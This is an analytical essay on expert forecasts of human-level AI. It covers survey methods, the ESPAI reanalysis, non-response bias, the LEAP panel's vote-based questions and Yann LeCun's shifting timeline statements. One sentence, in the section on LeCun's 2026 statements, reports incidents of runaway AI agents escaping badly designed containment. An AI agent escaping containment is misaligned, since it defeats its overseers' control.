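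In every round of the AI Impacts survey that Grace and colleagues analyze, the probability questions produced later dates. The researchers don't know which way of asking is more accurate. People may take the years offered as a hint about the sensible range, so that 10 years seems early and 40 seems late, but this is a guess.

This effect doesn't explain why HLMI dates became earlier after 2022, since AI Impacts also asked both ways that year. Even the 34-year wait from the probability questions in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year wait in 2022. The effect matters more when comparing ESPAI with other surveys, because a survey that only asks for years will tend to report an earlier date than one that only asks for probabilities.

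### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In 2024 Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers, changing several of the steps that turn thousands of replies into one date. Changing the curves made almost no difference, but merging the HLMI and FAOL answers moved the 50% year by decades.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can generally pass through two of a respondent's three answers but not all three. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest total squared error:

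error = (*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

Each *p* is a probability from the respondent, and each *q* is the curve's probability for the same date. The formula treats an error of five percentage points near 50% the same as one near 99%, where it changes the odds far more. One respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching the milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is only about 0.01, but the chance of the milestone taking longer fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

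Adamczewski found extremely poor fits like this for more than 15% of the answers and replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The group's forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The next step is to combine the forecasters' curves. Averaging the years doesn't work because it gives extreme doubt too much weight. In 2023 the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities for each year, which almost ignores extreme doubt. If one forecaster says 10%, lowering the other's forecast from 1% to 0.1% only lowers the average from 5.5% to 5.05%.

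Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. Adamczewski couldn't use it, because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single forecast of 0% would make the group's forecast 0%.

Adamczewski used the median probability for each year instead, with very low confidence that this was an improvement. The median is lower than the mean in early years and higher in later ones, so it makes the group look more certain about the timing. The difference is greatest for FAOL. For 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents in effect puts the chance near zero and another near 100%. The mean falls between the two, where few answers lie. The median depends on which group is larger, so it can rise quickly once a majority thinks FAOL will probably have arrived.

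Finally, Adamczewski put the HLMI and FAOL answers into one pool, giving each question equal weight. The results for three levels of probability are:

| Answers and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

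The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method and differs slightly from the published 2116.

Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% year from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski used the new curves and the median on each question separately, the 50% years stayed close to the published ones. Using the median has more effect on the 80% year. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the original HLMI forecast, even though it includes all the much later FAOL answers.

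Adamczewski's main argument for merging is that people otherwise quote whichever date suits them. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 results, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers rarely hear about the later FAOL date. Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts already combines the answers from people who gave years and people who gave probabilities. If averaging over one arbitrary choice of wording is reasonable, it is hard to object in principle to averaging over another.

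But merging the answers works only if respondents understood both questions to be about the same event. If many people in the FAOL group were predicting when automation would be adopted, 2073 mixes forecasts about capability with forecasts about what employers will do, and isn't a good date for either. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging, and 2073 is better treated as a sign of how much the wording matters than as a corrected forecast.

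The advice to report a range is sounder. Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. Even this range hides wide disagreement. A quarter of respondents put the chance for 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Researchers may not realize how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot."

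### Who answers

Better averaging can't correct for people who didn't take part. Of the researchers AI Impacts reached, 15% answered the survey in 2023 and about 10% did in 2024. To see how those who answered differed from the rest, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't.

People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. These differences change the survey's dates only if the groups also forecast differently, and mostly they don't. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI.

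Region is the exception. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compared, they gave earlier dates than respondents who had studied in North America. Because people in Asia responded less often, the published date may be too late, but probably only slightly. If they made up 40% of those invited, they would be about 34% of those who answered. Correcting for the missing six percentage points, with an 11-year difference in forecasts, would make a simple average less than a year earlier.

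The shortage of staff from frontier laboratories is harder to measure. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't fully reveal it, because researchers who have stopped publishing aren't on the invitation list. The "industry" category doesn't help much either, since it combines OpenAI with every other company whose staff publish at the six venues.

There is some evidence that academics and company researchers think differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. They came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more skeptical that AI would bring explosive growth. The interviews can't show how many years apart the two groups' dates for HLMI would be, because the sample was small and the question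 was about growth. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. If that happens, academics will be forecasting with less and less knowledge of the best systems.

Even so, adding laboratory staff in proportion to their numbers probably wouldn't change the date much. If they had made up a tenth of the 2023 sample, and all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2035, the whole sample's 50% year would have moved from 2047 to about 2043 or 2044. Their absence matters far more to someone who thinks they know better than other researchers and their answers should count for more.

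### Non-response and Grace's reply

A common criticism of ESPAI is that people who take advanced AI seriously are more willing to take a 15-minute survey about it. In principle, this could distort the dates badly. Suppose half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and half gave it 10%, for an average of 50%. If those expecting it soon had been twice as likely to respond, they would be only a third of those invited, and the average among everyone invited would be about 37%.

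Katja Grace responded to this criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025. She mainly defended the survey's results on the risk of human extinction, and some of her arguments work less well for the forecast dates.

In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey. If the other 5% had all given HLMI no chance by 2047, including them would lower a 50% average only to 47.5%. Grace adds that about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Their absence could bias the result more, but still not enough to move the date by decades.

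The vagueness of the invitation is a much weaker defense against selection bias for dates than for extinction. Grace says that recipients can't easily choose to take part because of their views on extinction, since the email doesn't mention it. But the email does mention "the future of AI progress", which people with strong opinions about the pace of AI would recognize as their subject. It also links to earlier rounds, which Grace defends partly by noting that the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. For the date questions, this adds to the concern, because recipients who read that abstract would see that the survey covers timelines.

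Grace's best evidence on extinction is that the median answer stays at 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts and worriers can't be producing that result. The FAQ doesn't report the same comparison for HLMI dates, but AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so other researchers could check.

The closest substitute is a question about how much thought respondents had given to when HLMI will arrive, to which only 7.6% answered "a great deal," according to Grace and colleagues. Even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the average chance by that year from 50% to about 46%. People with a special interest in timelines therefore can't account for most of the forecast. The date could still be too early if researchers who are somewhat impressed by AI were somewhat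 more likely to respond.

AI Impacts has learned very little from asking people why they declined. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain their reasons, and 12 people used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Most of the FAQ's evidence also comes from the 2023 round, so it can't show whether the lower response rate in 2024 made the bias worse.

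Grace suggests that a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If the higher payment brought in many more researchers and those researchers gave later dates for HLMI, the published dates would probably be too early.

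## Panels that are asked again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute pays the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about $167 per survey, more than three times what AI Impacts offers. LEAP also demands much more of its members, so it isn't the test of non-response that Grace suggested. They answer five or six questions roughly every month and explain their answers in writing, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets the institute see whether individuals change their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* was the first study to go back to the same AI researchers for a new forecast, but it did so only once and with a small group.

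### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, so it invited highly cited authors, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models, and staff at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND.

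Inviting people by employer can bring in company researchers whom ESPAI misses because they have stopped publishing. But only 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on the full candidate lists joined the panel. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many who worry about advanced AI, made up 14% of the people invited and 28% of those who answered.

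Murphy and colleagues correct for these differences by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and the main results hardly change. But weighting assumes that a laboratory employee who joined the panel thinks like one who declined, which nobody can check. A panel can also lose members over time. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by only 4% between the second and third.

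For comparison, the institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. ESPAI takes about 16 minutes. Of the superforecasters' explanations, 47% were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

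Panelists can win prizes for accuracy, while ESPAI pays the same whatever the answer. To reward honest answers, LEAP uses scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. A simple rule of this kind penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, then

expected penalty = *p* × (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*) × *r*²

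which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Someone who believes 80% and reports 80% expects a penalty of 0.16. Reporting 100% to look bold would raise it to 0.20.

The incentive works best for questions that resolve soon, because a prize awarded in 2100 would motivate few people. Murphy and colleagues plan to identify who forecasts accurately over short periods and then examine those people's long-term forecasts. It is not known whether skill at predicting next year's electricity use carries over to predicting AGI.

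LEAP also separates each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement among experts, which ESPAI's averaged curve combines. Suppose one expert centers a forecast on 2040 and another on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Individual uncertainty and disagreement then each contribute a variance of 100, half of the total. Murphy and colleagues found almost exactly this split across the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, with 49% of the variation coming from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. If all the experts came to agree on a central estimate, about half of the variation would remain.

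The disagreement doesn't follow professional lines. Forecasts from the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists rarely differed by more than chance would explain. This is evidence against the idea that economists are skeptical and company employees enthusiastic, though the evidence about employees is weak because the industry group included so few people from the leading companies.

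### The panel's date for AGI

The institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI in terms of non-physical work only. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labor. A footnote to the post sets a higher bar for quality, requiring AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The criteria in the main text are the better ones to quote with the result.

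The median expert put that probability at 80% and the 50% year at 2050, but the year applies only if a majority does agree before 2100. To get the overall chance by each date, multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

| Year | Chance by then, if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62.5% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
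| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% × 62.5% = 50%. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so if it rises in a straight line, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

The calculation is approximate because it multiplies one median by another, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Three invented panelists show how far off it can be:

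| Panelist | Chance that a majority agrees before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the overall chances is only 27%. The figures differ because A is certain of AGI but expects it late, while C doubts it will come but thinks it would come soon if it did. The shortcut works well if the people most confident in AGI also expect it soonest, as seems likely. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

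Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, so their earlier median is a little surprising. But the three-year difference is small compared with the experts' middle range of 2039 to 2065.

The gap between LEAP and ESPAI is harder to explain. LEAP's AGI needn't do physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than people do, so it should arrive before HLMI. Yet ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, and LEAP's matching date is about 2057. One possible reason is that LEAP's question covers "every primarily non-physical occupation." ESPAI's respondents also gave much later dates when asked about occupations rather than tasks. LEAP's machine also has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, which may make people picture a more impressive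 system than ESPAI's phrase "human workers" does.

The panel didn't revisit the date of AGI in its next two waves. Wave 9 covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Wave 10 covered longer lives, wealth and happiness, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The panel's latest answers on AGI are therefore from the spring of 2026 and predate the strongest models of the autumn.

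### Forecasting a vote

The AGI question asks what the panel will agree on, and an earlier LEAP question of this type caused trouble. In Wave 1, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists.

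Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote, his chance of winning the election is not 55%, and it can't be calculated from the vote share alone.

A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers could be. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that if it happens, 85% of panelists will recognize it, and that if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. (These figures are a rounded variant of titotal's.) The share of votes that the expert should expect is

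23% × 85% + 77% × 20% = 35%

According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. An expert who reasoned perfectly would therefore write 35% while believing 23%. The two numbers would match only if the expert trusted the whole panel to pick the right scenario.

The scoring rule matters more than Bouchard allowed. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again, and argued that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, since the experts will all know whether it happened. That is the best answer if the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the best answer is 51%. A forecast of votes can therefore equal a probability when everyone will agree about the outcome,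 but people are much less likely to agree about whether AI progress was "rapid."

Few respondents would do these calculations during a survey. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. If most people misread it in the way titotal suspects, the institute's original description of the 23% was accidentally close to the truth, but nobody knows how many did.

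By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid." Connacher Murphy, the paper's lead author, still defended the question's form because, although people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, the institute can count their votes and so reward good forecasts. Ezra Karger, another author, told titotal that the paper's five main findings didn't depend on this one question out of 18. That is fair, but the question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and readers were likely to quote it. titotal suggested asking people directly what they believe and adding a separate question that the institute can score.

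Bouchard had another complaint, which the correction doesn't address. Even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have raised their idea of normal progress. Murphy replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

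The AGI question avoids one of these problems because experts estimate the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of the vote. But they are still forecasting a vote, so an expert who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. This could make LEAP's dates later than its members' own dates for the technology, and may explain some of the gap with ESPAI.

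Panelists with very different views about AGI could all answer 80%. One might be certain that AGI will arrive but doubt that most colleagues would ever admit it. Another might think true general intelligence is centuries away but expect colleagues to accept a less capable system as AGI. The written explanations could help distinguish these views. For now, 2050 is best read as the panel's forecast of its own future opinion, which is probably related to the arrival of AGI but isn't the same event.

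### How the same people changed their minds

The post about Wave 8 announces that experts have updated their AI timelines, but the update it reports concerns AI's effect on society. The post includes no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050. In both Wave 1 and Wave 8, panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is reserved for changes like the rise of humans.

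The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times moved upward over about nine months, while the public hardly moved:

| Group | Average level, Wave 1 | Average level, Wave 8 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change in who answered can't explain this shift. Sarma and colleagues add that a panel may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

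Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If AI's progress over those months had clearly favored one side, we might expect fewer people to have moved so far the other way. The clearest change was in the level each expert thought most likely, with the share choosing "technology of the century" rising from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, "technology of the century" replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice.

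The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Superforecasters may have been catching up with the evidence, or they may have been influenced by the experts' forecasts. The institute publishes each wave's results, so a superforecaster who saw that the experts expected more from AI could reasonably have moved toward them. The two groups' agreement in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between people who had never seen each other's answers.

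### Metaculus and the Cybernews poll

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, people can revise their forecasts whenever they like. In December 2025 the median forecast there for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. Bouchard cited it while arguing that even these optimistic forecasters expected less progress than LEAP's "slow" scenario. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require a household robot, so the forecast is more relevant to HLMI, which includes physical work. If the forecast is about right, housework won't delay HLMI until the 2040s, though wiring a house or operating on a patient still might.

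The 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews from October 1 to 9, 2026, tended to expect AGI much sooner. According to Playtech.ro, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI was already here or would be by late 2031. Only 3.9% said it could never be built. The LEAP figures imply only about a 20% chance that a majority of panelists will agree on AGI by 2039.

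Most of that difference probably comes from the definition. Cybernews counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. It didn't require the system to cover every desk job or outperform a 90th-percentile professional. A researcher could therefore answer "already here" to Cybernews and "2050" to LEAP without contradiction.

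Timing may also have affected the answers. The Cybernews respondents had seen several months of new models that LEAP's panelists hadn't, and OpenAI had announced an "AGI era" in September, a claim that Live Science examines in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The poll asked people to choose a period, so it doesn't show how confident they were.

Cybernews surveyed 103 people, so chance alone could move the 22.3% by about eight percentage points in either direction, even if they had been drawn at random from all AI researchers. Respondents could qualify with a preprint or a reviewed paper, and 43.7% of them were in Europe, compared with 21.4% in North America.

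The respondents also had more doubts about current methods than their forecasts suggest. AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough according to 52.4% of them, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% said the same of superintelligence. Since 66% said that AGI will arrive by 2031 or already exists, at least 18% of the sample, or 19 people, must also think that it needs a breakthrough. Most of these people presumably expect a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet.

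## What Yann LeCun has said about the date

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs won't reach human level, but since 2024 he has suggested more than once that a different kind of AI might get there in about ten years. Some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll similarly combine doubts about current methods with fairly early dates. LeCun gives his dates in speeches, interviews and social media posts, usually as a rough range of years without a probability. Some of his best-known predictions are reporters' paraphrases.

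### His career and the move to AMI Labs

LeCun worked on learning algorithms at Bell Labs and then became a professor at New York University (NYU), according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to set up the research laboratory FAIR, and later became the company's chief AI scientist.

Early in 2023 Meta created a separate team for generative AI, which took many of FAIR's researchers and engineers and led the work on one of Meta's main LLMs. LeCun explained in the Financial Times' *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence* (2024) that FAIR, with about 500 staff, then turned to the longer-term goal of human-level AI. He plans to reach that goal with a world model, a learned model that predicts how the state of the world will change after an action. Former employees told Fortune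 (2025) that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" while Meta favored its commercial AI teams.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025. Hindustan Times attributes this to differences with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, over the direction of research. LeCun gave a milder account, which the news site Observer reported in June 2026. He said his new company began as a project inside FAIR with Zuckerberg's support, and that he left when Meta shifted its priorities toward catching up with competitors.

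The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeCun is its executive chairman and, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), still has his chair at NYU. He now stands to profit if world models beat LLMs, but he made the same argument while Meta was spending billions on LLMs.

### Statements from 2017 to 2025

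On April 5, 2017, LeCun spoke to a startup program at NYU's engineering school. Castellanos (2017) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that researchers were "still decades away" from machines that could match human intelligence. "Decades" is the reporter's summary. In the passage OODA Loop quotes from the article, LeCun said only that AGI was "still quite far" off and that no secretive company would produce it in five years.

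In 2023 LeCun told the BBC that AI would need years, or perhaps decades, to reach human level. According to Verdict, he called warnings that human-level AI was imminent "preposterously ridiculous" and expected machines to match a rat before they matched a person. Around December of that year he said AGI was "clearly not" coming in the next five years, according to The Decoder. That statement puts AGI no earlier than about the end of 2028 but sets no latest date.

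LeCun first gave a figure of ten years in his May 2024 interview with the Financial Times. He said it could take that long to achieve his vision of a new kind of AI system, which he hoped would give machines human-level intelligence.

At the Hudson Forum in October 2024, LeCun gave two time spans. He said human-level AI could be "years to decades" away. For his own design, he said it would take "years before we can get everything here to work, if not a decade." *Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024) led with the second span, and its headline said human-level AI might be ten years out. But a research program can take ten years to produce a working system that still falls short of human-level AI. The two spans describe the same event only if his design fully succeeds and nobody else reaches human-level AI first.

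LeCun's shortest estimate comes from a panel at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg Center, where he said AGI was still several years away, but not decades or centuries, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*. The article describes o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, as the company's latest model, so the panel probably took place around the turn of the year. This too is a paraphrase, and "several years" could mean four or nine.

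In early 2025 LeCun told the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large American conference, that many researchers thought "perhaps we have a shot within the next decade or so" at machines with "a blueprint that might eventually reach human level intelligence." This is a very cautious forecast, because he was describing what others thought and the decade is only the time needed to find the blueprint. Social Media Today, which quotes the talk, treats it as a sign that LeCun thinks AGI is possible but not close. LeCun also said he didn't believe the people who were raising money on the claim that human-level AI would arrive the next year.

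Within a few months, LeCun said "years to decades," then several years and not decades, and then perhaps a decade for a blueprint. These estimates differ from one another about as much as any of them differs from his "decades away" in 2017. They suggest that he stopped talking as if human-level AI must be decades off, but they vary too much to show how fast his predicted date is getting closer.

In November 2025, Fortune reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta and mentioned that world models might take about a decade to mature. Fortune was repeating something he had said before, not reporting a new forecast, so the article doesn't show that his date had slipped by a year or so since 2024.

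### Statements since he left Meta

LeCun spoke twice at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In his keynote on February 18, he said human-level AI was still years away. The next day, an interviewer asked whether people were on a path to creating the smartest mind humanity has ever known, and whether it would happen in our lifetime. He replied, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

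LeCun's forecasts of "years away" and "possibly not in mine" differ because the first was about matching people and the second about surpassing them. Later in the conversation he changed his mind in the middle of an answer: "We're still very far from that. We're not very far. We're getting close, right?" He was firm only that superintelligent systems would not arrive within two years.

His other statements of 2026 are vaguer still:

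- On April 1, in a lecture at Brown University (2026), he said that machines need a new approach to achieve human-like intelligence.
- In May, Capacity reported an interview with Axios in which he said that human-level AI wasn't coming any time soon and that researchers had a long history of optimism about it.
- On June 17, at the VivaTech conference, he said that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would not exist next year. The phrase is one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses for very powerful AI.
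- On October 12, in Seoul, he said that AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule humanity. The source is a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

LeCun's interview with Fortune, published on October 1, was mainly about risk. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun blamed recent incidents with runaway AI agents on badly designed containment.

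On November 20, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Two days later, LeCun replied on X to Elon Musk, who had said that superintelligence was here. LeCun called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence," since there were still no cars with level-5 autonomy, the ability to drive themselves anywhere a person could. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a user who answered that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, which is true, but only in some places. LeCun's claim is easier to defend with "level-5" than the one he made in February, when he said "we don't even have self-driving cars."

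In all of these statements, LeCun says when human-level or superhuman AI will not arrive, and he rules out less than he did in 2023. In February 2026 he said "not within two years," which excludes dates up to early 2028. In about December 2023 he had said "clearly not in the next 5 years," which excludes most of 2028 as well. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 could agree with everything he said about timing in 2026, as could someone who expected it in 2060.

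### What he says about LLMs

LeCun's views on how to reach human-level AI have changed much less than his views on when it will arrive. In May 2024 he said LLMs would never reason and plan as people do. In February 2026 he called them a dead end on the way to human-level AI, mainly because he thinks machines learn too little about the physical world from text.

However, his description of what LLMs can do has softened. In 2024 he said that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term." By February 2026 he acknowledged that they did more than retrieve information when writing code, and perhaps in some mathematics. In Seoul he exempted mathematics and software development from his claim that current AI only replays what people already know. At VivaTech he said that building better language models could be one path to human-level AI, though "kind of a slow way." This implies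 that the approach could eventually succeed rather than being a dead end. But one remark on stage is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, especially since he also argued for new paradigms in the same appearance.

LeCun has also forecast that LLMs will be largely obsolete within five years. People sometimes quote this next to his dates for human-level AI, but it is a forecast about which technology engineers will choose, not about when AI will reach human level. If world models replace LLMs in most products by 2030, and the best of them understand the world about as well as a cat does, LeCun will have been right about obsolescence while human-level AI could still be decades away. His obsolescence forecast would be wrong if a machine reached human level in 2032 by combining a world model with an LLM for language, though he would still be right that LLMs alone were not enough.

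### Why he rejects the term AGI

LeCun dislikes the word "general." In a talk in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said human intelligence is "quite specialized," so calling a human-like machine general is a misnomer. At Meta he preferred "advanced machine intelligence," or AMI, which he pronounces like the French word for friend.

The full argument is in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as walking and seeing, and poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. On this view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. People think of themselves as general because they rarely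 notice the problems they can't solve.

Goldfeder and colleagues then ask whether existing definitions of AGI are feasible, consistent and measurable. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it treats the abilities of a well-educated adult as general. They say OpenAI's can't be assessed because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. They consider definitions that cover every computable task infeasible, since a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks.

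Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is a good reply to the claim that brains are general in principle, but it matters little for forecasts. Surveys such as ESPAI are about the work that people actually do, and whether that range of work counts as "general" does not affect when machines will cover it.

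LeCun's goal is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI. The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence," which can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also do things people can't. HLMI doesn't require abilities that people lack, though it does cover unimportant tasks. Although LeCun rejects the term AGI, he told his interviewer in India that a machine surpassing human intelligence in all domains "will happen at some point."

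He also says that human-level AI won't be an event, because progress will be continuous and no set of tests will show whether machines are more intelligent than people. This is in tension with the paper, which came out the same month and recommends measuring how fast a system learns new tasks. If researchers can measure that, they can also say roughly when machines overtake people at it. A gradual change can still have a date, just as a child who grows slowly becomes taller than a parent at some point.

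### How he compares with the surveys

LeCun's idea of human-level AI includes driving and housework, so ESPAI's date for HLMI is the best survey figure to compare with his estimate. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

| LeCun's statement | ESPAI round closest in time | 50% year for HLMI | Wait from the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Decades away" (April 2017, paraphrase) | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
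| Years, perhaps decades (2023) | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| "Years to decades"; perhaps ten years for his own design (October 2024) | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

LeCun is not an outlier in any of these rows. If his design took ten years from October 2024 and reached human level, HLMI could arrive around 2034, eight years before the survey's 50% year of 2042. The "several years" from the Johns Hopkins panel would be sooner still. His remark about his own lifetime points to a later date. He was 65 when he made it, and a man of that age can expect to live roughly another 20 years, so "possibly not in mine" leaves real chances of arrival both before and after the mid-2040s. Those years are close to the survey's 2042, and the events are similar, because a mind that surpasses people in every domain would meet much of the definition of HLMI.

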